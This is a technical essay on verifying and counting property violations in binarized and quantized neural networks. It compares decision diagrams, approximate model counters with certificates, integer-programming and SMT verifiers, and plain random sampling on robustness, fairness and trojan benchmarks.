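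The test network had 64 input bits and five hidden neurons, and it distinguished handwritten 0s from 8s. For one of the images, a drawing of a smiling face, the learner took 25,645 seconds (about seven hours) at distance 5, while the journal version's tool took 0.09 seconds. At distance 6, the learner timed out and the journal version's tool took a quarter of a second. Learning treats the network largely as a black box, so it makes little use of the fact that every neuron is a simple threshold.

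Even a complete formula is a poor starting point if it hides that structure. Zhang and colleagues tried to build diagrams from NPAQ's clauses, and all 12 attempts exceeded 8 hours. They also turned finished diagrams into clauses for NPAQ's counter, which was usually slower than using NPAQ's own encoding.

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, do use the structure. Their networks have binary inputs and step activations, but the weights can be any real numbers, a usage of "binary neural network" that *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) shares. One of their neurons outputs 1 when

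1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

Checking the eight inputs shows that this happens exactly when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. Despite the untidy weights, the neuron has the same four-node diagram as before, with the edges for C swapped.

For a neuron with n inputs and real weights, Shi and colleagues give a worst-case bound on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 inputs. If the weights and the threshold are integers, the bound falls to the order of n·W, where W is the sum of their absolute values. Scaling and truncating real weights turns them into integers but slightly changes the network. Shi and colleagues report that this let them handle neurons with hundreds of inputs instead of dozens.

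They then compile the whole network into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), a generalization of the BDD that can branch on whole formulas instead of single bits. Some functions have exponentially smaller SDDs than BDDs, and counting still takes time proportional to the diagram's size. Joining two SDDs also takes fairly little computation, but the result can again grow at every step, so there is no comparable guarantee on the size of the SDD for a whole network.

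Shi and colleagues use the compiled network to measure average robustness, which is the smallest number of bits one must flip to change the output, averaged over all 2ⁿ inputs. They found two digit networks that both had very high accuracy but differed greatly on this measure. However, a high average can be misleading, because a network that gave almost every input the same answer would look extremely robust. For example, the "at least two of three" neuron averages 1.25 flips and the "all three" neuron averages 1.625. The "all three" neuron scores higher mainly because it outputs 0 on seven of the eight inputs, so more inputs are far from a change.

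### What else the diagram can answer

Building the diagram takes most of the time. In the journal version's robustness tests, counting on a finished diagram took less than 5 seconds on average in every setting, even where building the diagram had taken more than 20 minutes. Further questions about the same region can therefore be answered quickly, while NPAQ would need a new formula and a new run for many of them.

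One such question is which wrong labels the network gives. The 2021 network with layers of 50 and 20 classifies one image of a 9 correctly. Of the 5,051 images within two pixels of it, the network labels 4,088 as 9, 459 as 4 and 429 as 8, with the other 75 spread over five digits. It labels none of them as 1 or 3. This could matter to an engineer, since some mistakes are worse than others. Zhang and colleagues write that mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable, but mistaking a tree for a car is not.

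The tool can also find the largest distance at which the share of violating inputs stays below a chosen limit. It starts at distance 3. If the share is too high, it intersects the diagrams with smaller and smaller balls. If the share is low enough, it adds only the images at distance exactly 4, then 5, and so on, without rebuilding what it already has. With a limit above 0, the answer is only local, because the share can fall again at greater distances.

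With the limit set to 0, the journal version found a safe distance of 0 in 18 of 30 cases on three networks with 100 inputs, meaning that flipping one particular pixel changes the answer. The network with 784 inputs and four layers of 50 had safe distances from 1 to at least 6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this network is much more robust, but part of the difference comes from pixel size. One pixel of a 10 × 10 image covers nearly eight times the area of one pixel of a 28 × 28 image, so six small pixels cover less of the picture than one large one.

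The diagrams also yield explanations. A prime-implicant explanation is a minimal set of input values that guarantees a class, whatever the remaining bits in the region are. For the "at least two of three" neuron, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 together explain the output 1, and so does either of the other two pairs. Essential features are the values that all inputs of a class share. This neuron has none for the output 1, because each bit is 0 in one of the inputs 011, 101 and 110. For the "all three" neuron, all three bits are essential.

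Zhang and colleagues tried this on an image of a 0, letting the 28 pixels of the top row vary and fixing the other 756. The explanation required no particular value in the top row, so the network answers 0 for all 268 million combinations. Sampling alone could not have established this exact result. But it explains little about how the network recognizes a 0, since the fixed pixels contain nearly the whole digit. Letting many more pixels vary would make the explanation more informative but the diagram much harder to build.

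## How much faster has counting become, and can a count be checked?

Decision diagrams give exact counts for small regions, but a trojan count with 96 free bits still needs an approximate counter. NPAQ's counter spent nearly all its time in a SAT solver, which had to process millions of clauses, most of them encoding the sorting of bits. Newer counters represent each neuron as a single "at least k" constraint instead of clauses. The best of them is several times faster and can also write a certificate that a separate program checks.

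### One neuron, two tallies

A SAT solver alternates between guessing the value of a variable and working out which other values that guess forces, a step called propagation. A sequential counter can use thousands of helper variables to encode one neuron, so one new input value can set off a long chain of small deductions.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard removed the chain in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. Their solver, MiniSatCS, stores the whole neuron as one constraint and keeps running tallies of its literals. Yang and colleagues use the same idea in CryptoMiniSat-BNN, the solver inside their counter. For each neuron it tracks T, the number of literals known to be true, and U, the number still unassigned. With threshold k and output y, six rules cover everything the neuron can force:

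| Output y | Tallies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T + U < k | contradiction |
| 1 | T + U = k | all unassigned literals are true |
| 0 | T ≥ k | contradiction |
| 0 | T = k − 1 | all unassigned literals are false |
| unknown | T ≥ k | y is 1 |
| unknown | T + U < k | y is 0 |

To find inputs on which the "at least two of three" neuron outputs 0, the solver starts with T = 0 and U = 3, where no rule applies. It guesses x₁ = 1, which makes T = 1 and U = 2. Now T = k − 1, so x₂ and x₃ must both be 0, which gives the violating input 100. If the output is unknown instead, setting x₁ and x₂ to 0 leaves T + U = 1, so the solver sets y to 0 without assigning x₃.

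The native solver still writes some clauses, because it learns from contradictions. If y is 0 but x₁ and x₂ are both 1, it records (y ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) to avoid reaching the same contradiction again. It writes such clauses only as needed, while an encoding without helper variables would have to list all of them in advance.

CryptoMiniSat-BNN also keeps its learned clauses short. If all three inputs are 1 while y is 0, MiniSatCS puts all three into the learned clause, which excludes only the input 111. CryptoMiniSat-BNN includes only k of them, here two, so its clause also excludes 110.

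Jia and Rinard report that native constraints made yes-or-no verification more than 100 times faster than an unmodified SAT solver. On the 960 robustness formulas from 2019, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was about twice as fast as their solver, MiniSatCS. It took at most 75 seconds per formula to determine whether a violating input exists, while MiniSatCS took up to 309.

### Adding the XORs

An approximate counter also needs a solver that handles random XOR constraints, which MiniSatCS does not. Yang and Meel (2021), in *Engineering an Efficient PB-XOR Solver*, built the first counter to combine XORs with pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over bits with whole-number weights. A neuron takes two of them. For "at least two of three", they are

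x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2(¬y) ≥ 2 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 + 2y

The first requires at least two 1s when y is 1, and the second allows at most one 1 when y is 0. Each allows anything for the other value of y.

Their first attempt barely helped. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, it finished 804 of 1,076 formulas about robustness, trojans and fairness, while the clause-based ApproxMC finished 802. The problem was that the solver processed the XORs only after it had drawn every possible conclusion from the inequalities. Suppose x₁ = 0 forces x₂ = 0, which forces x₃ = 0, and so on through a thousand variables, and an XOR requires an odd number of 1s among the first three. The XOR fails as soon as x₃ is 0, but the solver sets the other 997 variables before it checks the XOR.

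Checking the XORs after every new value raised the total to 892. The best version finished 912. It keeps the lazy order but saves useful consequences of the XORs as ordinary inequalities, which lets it detect similar conflicts early.

The speed cost no accuracy. With the same random seed, the new counter, ApproxMC-PB, drew the same XORs as ApproxMC and returned the same estimates. Where an exact count was available, the average error was 3.7%, against a permitted 80%. (That average flatters the method a little if it includes formulas with fewer than 73 solutions, which ApproxMC counts exactly.)

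### Five counters on the same formulas

Yang and colleagues then combined native neurons and XORs in one solver to build a counter, ApproxMC-BNN. They compared it with four other counters on the 960 robustness formulas, allowing 5,000 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory per formula. The approximate counters used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, as in 2019.

| Counter | Method | Formulas finished | Average time per finished formula |
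|---|---|---|---|
| PBCount | exact, inequalities | 0 | none |
| Ganak | exact, clauses | 424 | about 1,500 s |
| ApproxMC | approximate, clauses | 770 | about 770 s |
| ApproxMC-PB | approximate, inequalities | 816 | about 280 s |
| ApproxMC-BNN | approximate, native neurons | 868 | about 190 s |

The last column is calculated from the published scores, which average the running times but count each unfinished formula as 10,000 seconds. The column understates the progress somewhat, because the better counters also finished harder formulas. Even so, replacing clauses with native neurons seems to have made counting roughly four times faster, not hundreds of times.

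Ganak's result is hard to interpret because the solver had finished only one of 1,076 formulas in Yang and Meel's test four years earlier, and Yang and colleagues do not explain the improvement. The most likely reason is that they used a newer version.

Counting failing inputs also remains much harder than finding one. ApproxMC-BNN calls the same solver that answers the yes-or-no question in at most 75 seconds, but 92 of the 960 counts were still unfinished after 83 minutes. The counter has to repeatedly find dozens of solutions and prove each time that no more exist, under XOR constraints that tie the input bits together.

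### What a certificate contains

The Isabelle/HOL proof of ApproxMC's guarantee covers the algorithm but not the program that runs it. That program is large and optimized, and a bug in it could produce a wrong count with no visible sign. Tan and colleagues therefore had the counter write a certificate for each run, and Yang and colleagues extended the scheme to native neurons.

For each of the counter's rounds, the certificate records

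- m, the number of XORs at which fewer than 73 solutions remain,
- at least 73 different solutions that satisfy the formula and the first m − 1 XORs, and
- all the solutions that remain after m XORs, of which there are at most 72.

A separate program, the checker, confirms that m is in the permitted range, that every listed solution satisfies the formula and the XORs, and that no two solutions in a list have the same input bits. The first list then proves that m − 1 XORs were too few. The second list is harder to check because the counter might have left solutions out, so the checker adds constraints that exclude every solution on the list and requires a proof that the resulting formula has no solution.

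The solver produces that proof, and a second checker verifies it step by step. For example, a step might derive (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) from the "at least two of three" neuron when its output is 0. The checker assumes the opposite, that x₁ and x₂ are both 1. The tally T is then 2, which contradicts the output of 0, so the checker accepts the step. A formal proof shows that this second checker is correct down to its machine code.

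The checker does not have to repeat the search for m. Adding XORs can only remove solutions, so the lists for m − 1 and m prove that the counter stopped at the right m. At δ = 0.2, there are also only 9 rounds to check, instead of the 67 given by the 2016 formula. Each round fails with probability at most 0.36, so the chance that five or more of the nine fail is at most 19%. A certificate therefore needs about nine proofs that no solutions are left, although the counter may have called its solver thousands of times.

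### What the certificate leaves out

Tan and colleagues call their results correct "modulo randomness" because both the counter and the checker receive their random bits from an outside generator, which the user has to trust. The checker builds the XORs from these bits itself, so the counter cannot choose them. Given truly random bits, the checker accepts a count outside the tolerance with probability at most δ, whatever the counter does, and it would never accept a count from a counter that always produced nonsense.

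A certified count is still an estimate. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, a formula with 180 solutions has a certified count of 184.

A certificate also doesn't show how many times someone ran the counter. A company could rerun it with new random bits until it got an unusually low estimate, and the certificate for that run would still be valid. An auditor can prevent this by supplying the random bits. The auditor would also have to check that the formula describes the right network and the right property, because the certificate takes the formula as given.

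### From 41 certified counts to 827

Dropping the clauses made a very large difference for certification, but not for plain counting. Yang and colleagues ran both versions on the 960 formulas with 16 gigabytes of memory and 5,000 seconds for each tool.

| | Clauses | Native neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Counted, with a certificate written | 663 | 832 |
| Counted and fully checked | 41 | 827 |

Tan and colleagues' clause-based checker confirmed 84.7% of the certificates it received on formulas from other areas, but only 6% here, because helper variables make the certificates much larger. A certificate must list every variable's value in every solution, and the largest clause encodings have about 3.5 million variables, while the same network in native form needs only hundreds. With more than 73 solutions per round and nine rounds, the clause-based certificate for such a network would contain over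 two billion values.

Yang and colleagues report an overall speedup of 218-fold. This figure combines counting and checking, and it averages only over the formulas that both versions fully certified, of which there are at most 41. It is a fair measure of how much faster a checked count has become, but someone who only wants the count should expect something closer to the fourfold gain above.

ApproxMC-BNN finished slightly fewer formulas when it wrote certificates (832, compared with 868 without them), even though the certifying version had four times as much memory.

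Checking counts has already exposed a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN. When a neuron's output is 0, the program rewrites the neuron's condition to keep it in "at least" form, so "fewer than two of x₁, x₂, x₃" becomes "at least two of ¬x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃". The tallies should then count inputs that are 0, but the program did not switch them, so it could count an input of 1 as a true literal and draw false conclusions. Yang and colleagues found the bug when they ran the benchmark through the checkers, and they write that ordinary testing would have had trouble finding it.

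A year earlier, Tan and colleagues had similarly found an error in the solver's handling of XORs, a slight bias in how ApproxMC drew its random bits, and an infinite loop that certain random seeds could trigger. No user had reported any of these bugs, which I find a stronger argument for certificates than any of the timings.

### Faster counting, but of the same small networks

All 960 formulas come from the 2019 study, which used images of 100 black-or-white pixels and networks with at most about 51,000 weights and biases. They show that counting has become faster, but not that it works for larger networks.

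The formulas are also easier than they look, because even the largest regions have only about 75 million images. A program could get every count exactly by running the network on each image, probably within a minute or so per formula. The benchmark is fine for comparing counters, but none of its answers requires one. Yang and colleagues left out the trojan and fairness formulas, which do require a counter. They also did not compare their counter with BDD4BNN, the natural alternative on small regions.

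Yes-or-no verification has reached larger BNNs. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) tested networks on full MNIST images with 784 greyscale pixels. The largest network has hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, with about 623,000 weights in total, and misclassifies 2.3% of test images. They treat verification as an optimization problem, looking for the permitted change to an image that gives a wrong class the greatest lead over the right one. If no wrong class can take a positive lead, the network is robust to every permitted change to that image.

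To speed this up, they search the network layer by layer for neurons that no permitted change can flip and for pairs of neurons that restrict each other. For the largest network, with an hour for each attempt, this search raised the average change they could prove harmless from 2.17 to 3.88, where 1 is the change from a black pixel to a white one. The earlier approach, which solved a separate problem for each wrong class, reached only 0.64. Such a proof gives a count, because it shows that there are exactly 0 violating inputs. If a violating input exists, however, the method finds one but does not count any others.

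Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) used a simpler program of the same kind in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*. They report verifying MNIST networks in about 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for full-precision networks. But their full-precision times are identical to those Jia and Rinard quote from earlier work on convolutional networks, so the comparison may mix different network designs and machines.

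Special hardware may also speed up the search for single failures. In *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose a memory chip that uses random trial and gradual improvement to search for input changes that make the network fail. They project that it would converge 178 times faster than an ordinary processor. They confirm each failure by running the network on the changed input, so any failure found is real. However, the search can't prove that no failures exist, and it doesn't count them.

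### Training networks to be easy to verify

Jia and Rinard also changed the networks themselves. One way to make a BNN easier to analyse is to set many weights to 0, which removes literals from the constraints. The usual method sets to 0 the weights that stay small during training. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, this mostly removes weights from the later layers and leaves the filters dense.

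Their alternative, BinMask, gives each weight a second trainable number that determines only whether the weight is used. On MNIST, both methods removed just over 80% of the weights, but BinMask removed 91% of those in the first layer, compared with 16% for the other method. The average solving time for 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell from 97.6% to 97.4%.

For a larger network, they added a penalty on high thresholds. They write each neuron as "at most b literals are true", where b is the threshold. This is equivalent to the "at least" form with negated literals. A small b helps because the solver can determine the output as soon as b + 1 literals are true. If the literals behaved like coin tosses, the output would also be most predictable when b was far from half the number of literals.

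| Images | Penalty | Average b | Average solving time | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 148 | 2,443 s | 98.9% | 89.2% |
| MNIST | strongest | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.3% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR | none | 124 | 206 s | 53.9% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR | strongest | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.2% | 24.7% |

On MNIST this trade-off is clearly worthwhile. On the colour photographs of CIFAR, the network withstands attacks better but loses more than a third of its accuracy. The attack column also overstates robustness, because the standard attack used can miss violating inputs. Exact verification found that the last network in the table is both correct and robust on only 20.1% of images, compared with 24.7% under the attack.

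These times are all for yes-or-no questions. Low thresholds and sparse weights would probably speed up counting too, because ApproxMC-BNN's solver relies on the same kind of tallies. But the speedup may be much smaller, because each random XOR that a counter adds involves about half of the input bits, however sparse the network is.

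## Does counting work for networks with more than one bit per value?

Counting works in principle for these networks, but no one seems to have published a count for one. This gap matters because one-bit networks are uncommon in practice, as Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) acknowledge in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, which mentions a Tesla driving computer designed for 8-bit networks. Programs that answer the yes-or-no question exist for networks of 4 to 10 bits. A counter has to call such a program thousands of times, so the program's speed gives a rough idea of how far counting is from being practical.

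### From bits to whole numbers

Using more bits per input value increases the number of inputs to count, but using more bits per weight does not, because weights are constant once training ends. An 8-bit pixel is a number from 0 to 255, equal to 128 times its first bit plus 64 times its second, and so on down to 1 times its last. A neuron that adds up pixels therefore adds up their bits, each multiplied by a power of two.

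Suppose a neuron with sign activation has two 2-bit inputs, X and Y, and outputs 1 when X + Y ≥ 4. If a and b are the bits of X, and c and d those of Y, the condition is

2a + b + 2c + d ≥ 4

Six of the 16 inputs satisfy it. This is a pseudo-Boolean constraint, which Yang and Meel's counter accepts directly. A weight of -1 still just negates literals, because flipping both bits of X gives 3 − X. A BNN with greyscale inputs thus differs from an ordinary one only in its first layer. (CryptoMiniSat-BNN would need a change there, since its tallies count every true literal as 1.)

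Ternary weights, which can be -1, 0 or +1, need nothing new, because a weight of 0 removes a literal. Ternary activations take two bits each and leave one of the four bit patterns unused.

Hidden neurons with several bits are more complicated to handle. Such a neuron multiplies its inputs by whole-number weights, adds the products, divides by a power of two, rounds, and clips the result to the permitted range. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 6-bit values, in which 16 stands for the real number 1. One neuron has weights 9 and -20. For inputs 10 and 2, the sum is 90 − 40 = 50, and 50/16 = 3.125 rounds to 3. For inputs 10 and 5, the sum is -10, so the output is clipped to 0 because outputs must lie between 0 and 63.

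Clauses can describe all of these steps. The basic part is a full adder, a circuit that adds three bits and returns the sum as two bits. Encoding it takes two helper variables and 14 clauses. Multiplying by a fixed weight means adding shifted copies of the input, so 6x becomes 4x + 2x. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) also uses this replacement. Dividing by 16 and rounding down drops the last four bits, and clipping takes a few comparisons.

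As with sequential counters, the input fixes every helper variable, so the count stays correct. But the formulas become very large. A full adder turns three bits into two, so adding up B bits takes roughly B full adders. For a neuron with 784 inputs, B is 784 if the inputs are one bit each, but about 22,000 if they are 8 bits each and the weights have three or four 1s in binary. The larger case needs about 300,000 clauses for one neuron and 20 million for a layer of 64, while the largest formula in the 2019 study had 6.2 million.

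Decision diagrams have a similar problem. A diagram for a one-bit neuron with 784 inputs has to distinguish at most 785 running totals. If the inputs are 8-bit pixels, tested one after another, and the weights are still ±1, the running total can take up to 199,921 values. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had built BDD4BNN, write that these methods "can hardly be extended" to multi-bit networks.

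### How many inputs there are

A 28 × 28 image with 8 bits per pixel has 6,272 input bits. If each pixel may move by at most 2 levels in either direction, it has up to five possible values, and the region contains up to 5⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Most MNIST pixels are fully black and can only get lighter, which leaves them three values each, but the number of images still has hundreds of digits.

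The XOR method works unchanged because its guarantee only requires that any two inputs differ in at least one bit. Suppose we store each pixel's change in 3 bits and exclude the three unused patterns. The image then has 2,352 free bits, and a random XOR includes about 1,200 of them. If 1% of the 10⁵⁴⁸ images break the rule, the counter needs about 1,800 XORs to get down to 64 solutions. The trojan counts in 2019 needed about 90 XORs of around 50 bits each.

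Regions in which only a few pixels change are far smaller. Letting any one pixel take any value gives 199,921 images, including the original, and a laptop could run a small network on all of them in seconds. Two pixels give about 20 billion images, which should be manageable on a graphics chip, but three give over 10¹⁵. So for changes to one or two pixels, running the network on every image gives an exact count at any bit width.

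### How far the yes-or-no verifiers reach

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) introduced the first complete verifier for multi-bit networks in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* They wrote the network as a bit-vector formula, whose variables are fixed-width binary numbers, and gave it to an SMT solver, a program that extends SAT solving to arithmetic and other theories. Their MNIST network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and each pixel could shift by 1 or 2 levels. The median time per image was 18 minutes at 6 bits and roughly doubled with each extra bit, reaching almost 9 hours at 10 bits.

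Even this result depended on repeatedly splitting each sum into halves. When the formula instead added the products one after another, the solver took over 3 hours at 6 bits and ran past the 16-hour limit on every wider network. The verifier also handled a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons at 6 bits, but timed out on every image at 7 bits.

Henzinger and colleagues first compute a range of possible values for each neuron. They can then use numbers with fewer bits and drop any part of the clipping rule that can never apply. On a 6-bit digit network, this cut the median time for solved images from 2,798 seconds to 5. Simplifying the clipping mattered most. Without it, the verifier solved 88 of 391 cases instead of 318.

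QVIP uses integer programming instead. It treats the rounded and clipped output as a staircase and gives each step a 0/1 variable, exactly one of which must be 1. Ranges reduce the number of variables here too. In the example with weights 9 and -20, if the inputs 10 and 2 may each move by up to 4 without going below 0, the neuron can only output values from 0 to 8, so it needs 9 variables instead of 64.

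Zhang and colleagues compared the two verifiers on 6-bit networks, allowing 2 hours per image. The QVIP figures below are from single-threaded runs, and the other verifier also ran on one thread.

| Hidden layers | Largest shift per pixel | Settled by Henzinger and colleagues' verifier | Settled by QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 4 | 55% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 100 | 4 | 0% | 81% |
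| 64, 32 | 1 | 42% | 98% |
| 64, 32 | 4 | 0% | 20% |

The table also suggests that the older result came from a smaller network than its paper states. Henzinger and colleagues describe hidden layers of 64 and 32 and report settling every image at a shift of 1. But Zhang and colleagues, who reused that network, list only the layer of 64. The older verifier also settled just 42% of images on a network with both layers.

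More bits do not always make verification slower. At a shift of 6, QVIP settled only 4% of images on the 6-bit network with layers of 64 and 32, but it settled all of them on the 8-bit and 10-bit versions, averaging about a second per image. These networks were trained with rounding switched on, and those with more bits were more robust. Verification is hardest when the permitted shift is close to the largest one the network can withstand, and a shift of 6 was probably well below that limit for the 8-bit and 10-bit networks.

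At a shift of 30, none of the 100 images tested on one 6-bit network was robust, so here too the yes-or-no answer eventually becomes the same for every image.

Later verifiers cover more realistic networks. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) supports more activation functions. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues encode the exact rounding scheme of the PyTorch software library, where the scale need not be a power of two. They report that their verifier handles networks more than twice as large as earlier tools could, and that adding ranges and a quick search for violating inputs makes it up to 100 times faster than plain integer programming.

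Exact methods still "struggle to scale", according to Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*. Their own approximate method encloses the possible outputs of the original and the quantized network in simple geometric shapes and bounds the difference between them. This can prove that quantization never changes an output by more than a certain amount, but it doesn't count the inputs on which the change is large.

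### A property can hold at one width and fail at another

Giacobbe and colleagues showed that a verification result for the original network, or for a version with more bits per value, need not carry over to a version with fewer, nor the other way around. The cause is rounding. In their example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one bit after the binary point, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three, so the rounded value goes down and then up again as precision increases.

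Suppose a device takes one of the 16 values 0, 1/16, …, 15/16 as input and sounds an alarm when the rounded value is at least 0.3. Ties round up.

| Bits after the point | 5/16 becomes | Alarm on 5/16? | Inputs that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | yes | 12 |
| 2 | 1/4 | no | 10 |
| 3 | 3/8 | yes | 11 |
| no rounding | 5/16 | yes | 11 |

The property "the alarm sounds on 5/16" holds at one bit, fails at two and holds again at three, though the count changes by only one or two inputs. When a property fails after quantization, a count would therefore help an engineer tell whether it fails on a few inputs or on a large share of them.

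The same thing happens in trained networks. Giacobbe and colleagues found images on which the 7-bit version of their digit network was robust while the 9-bit and 10-bit versions were not. Verifying the real-valued network gave the wrong verdict on the quantized one for 28% of 244 images at 6 bits and 0.8% at 10 bits. The 28% probably reflects accuracy more than robustness, because the 6-bit network classified only 73% of these images correctly to begin with.

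They also tested fairness, on a network that predicts students' maths scores. Among pairs of students who differ only in gender, the largest possible gap in predicted score was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average error hardly changed, so ordinary testing would have missed the wider gap. But the maximum doesn't show whether quantization widened the gap for many students or for one unusual combination of features. The features, such as parents' education and whether the student took a preparation course, have only a few possible values each, so one could find out by running the network on every pair.

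### What stands in the way of a count

Published counts appear to cover only networks with one-bit inputs and activations. Jia and Rinard's work on three-valued networks, which Zhang and colleagues cite, checks only whether a network fails on any input.

General counters for bit-vector formulas exist. *Approximate Probabilistic Inference via Word-Level Counting* (Chakraborty, Meel and colleagues, 2015) presents the first approximate counter whose random conditions apply to whole binary numbers instead of single bits, so that an SMT solver can work with them directly. A newer tool, *CSB* (2026), counts and samples the solutions of bit-vector formulas. In principle, such a counter could take the formula from a yes-or-no verifier and count the distinct inputs among its solutions.

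The difficulty lies in the solver. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* notes that the speed of word-level counting seems to depend closely on how the solver handles the original formula together with the random conditions. With 2,352 free bits and nine rounds, the counter would make roughly 8,000 calls. At 5 seconds each, the median for Henzinger and colleagues' verifier, these would take a manageable total of about 11 hours. The actual time would probably be longer, because that median is for a formula with no XORs, on images the verifier managed to solve. Many of the counter's calls would include over a thousand XORs, each linking more than a thousand bits.

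Integer programming is the faster method for the network itself, but it handles XORs poorly. An integer programming solver saves time by first letting whole-number variables take fractional values, which often rules out large parts of the search. An XOR that requires an odd number of 1s becomes "the sum of these bits equals 2z + 1", where z is a whole number. If z can be a fraction, every combination of bits satisfies this equation, so it rules out nothing. A multi-bit counter needs a solver that handles both arithmetic and parity well, and the existing verifiers are built for arithmetic.

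Complexity theory doesn't rule out counting for networks with more than one bit per value. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that deciding whether a failing input exists is still NP-complete at any fixed precision, as it is for BNNs.

It would probably be easiest to start with a network that is binarized except for its greyscale inputs, and to fix most of the pixels. If 30 pixels can each move up to 2 levels in either direction, there are 5³⁰ images, or about 10²¹, far too many to run one by one. But encoding them takes only 90 free bits, slightly fewer than the 96 in the trojan counts that NPAQ finished in 2019.

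## When is random sampling enough?

The simplest way to estimate a violation density is to run the network on random inputs and see what share of them break the rule. Sampling needs no formula or solver, and it works on networks of any size and bit width. It is accurate whenever violations are reasonably common. In most of the published counts for BNNs, either violations are that common or the input region is so small that a program could check every input.

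### How many draws a density needs

Suppose a program draws N inputs independently from a region with true density p, and let q be the share of them that break the rule. The Chernoff bounds limit the chance that q is misleading. In the form that Baluta and colleagues use in their later work on sampling, they are

probability that q ≥ p + η is at most e^(−Nη²/(3p))

probability that q ≤ p − η is at most e^(−Nη²/(2p))

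To match NPAQ's guarantee, q must be within a factor of 1.8 of p with probability at least 80%. The estimate is too high if q exceeds 1.8p, so η is 0.8p and the first bound becomes e^(−0.213Np). It is too low if q falls below p/1.8, so η is 0.444p and the second bound becomes e^(−0.099Np). Both bounds depend only on Np, the expected number of violations in the sample. At Np = 20 they are 1.4% and 13.9%, which add up to less than the permitted 20%, so about 20/p draws are enough.

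This is more than necessary, since calculating the probabilities directly shows that about 6/p draws would be enough. Greater accuracy doesn't require very many draws either. By the rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), getting an error of 10% takes about 100/p draws.

Since p isn't known in advance, one can keep sampling until the twentieth violation and estimate p as 20 divided by the number of draws. The same two bounds show that this estimate is off by more than a factor of 1.8 at most 12% of the time. However, if there are no violations, the program never stops.

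Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, ran 5 billion random inputs through a network with two layers of 256 neurons in about 20 minutes, or roughly 4 million a second. Most of the BNNs in the 2019 study are smaller than that network.

| Density | Example | Draws (20/p) | Time at 4 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | single-layer digit network, up to 2 pixels changed | 182 | under a millisecond |
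| 0.0015 | lowest trojan count of 2019 | about 13,000 | 3 milliseconds |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | a hypothetical rare failure | about 2 × 10¹³ | two months |

### Most published counts did not need a counter

All 55 trojan counts that NPAQ finished are at least 0.15%, so about 13,000 random images with the trigger would have been enough for any of them. Of the 36 fairness shares, the smallest above zero is 2.07%, which takes fewer than 1,000 random pairs. Drawing the inputs is easy in both cases, because a program only has to pick one of two values at random for each free pixel, or a random category for each attribute of a census record.

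The other 960 formulas concern robustness, and their regions are small enough to check every input. At the speed above, even the largest region would take about 20 seconds, whereas NPAQ exceeded its 24-hour limit on 26 of these formulas.

Baluta and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the set of images within k changed bits of an input is "too large to check for misclassification one-by-one". This is true of the 300 trillion images that differ from a full-size digit in at most six pixels, but the regions they tested were small enough to check this way.

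They also give several reasons for not using random sampling. The main one is that estimating the probability of rare events takes an intractable number of draws, as the last row of the table shows. They add that rare events arise in security, but they cite other people's work for this. The only possible example among their own results is a fairness share printed as 0.00%.

They also argue that no sampling method can be fast in general unless NP = RP. This rules out a method that is fast at every density, however small, but not one that is fast at a density of 11%.

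Their third argument is that checking whether two networks are similar in distribution takes on the order of √(2ⁿ) samples for n input bits, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 bits. This seems to be a bound for a harder problem, in which one sees only samples from two unknown distributions. Someone who has both networks can run them on the same inputs and count how often they disagree. If the networks disagree on 1% of inputs, 2,000 draws are enough for this.

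NPAQ's running time hardly depends on the density, so its user does not have to know beforehand whether violations are rare. Trying a short sampling run first removes most of this advantage. An hour at 4 million draws a second is enough for densities down to about one in a billion, and if it turns up 20 violations, the user does not need to build a formula.

### Where counting earns its cost

An auditor might have a trusted network with 100 input bits and a copy that someone may have tampered with. If the copy behaves differently only when 40 particular bits have particular values, unknown to the auditor, the two networks disagree on one input in 2⁴⁰. A billion random inputs would almost certainly show no difference, even though the networks differ on 2⁶⁰ inputs. An approximate counter needs about 54 XOR constraints to reduce these to 64, fewer than it needed for most of the trojan counts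 in 2019. Whether the counter finishes depends on how hard the formula is for the solver, not on how rare the disagreements are.

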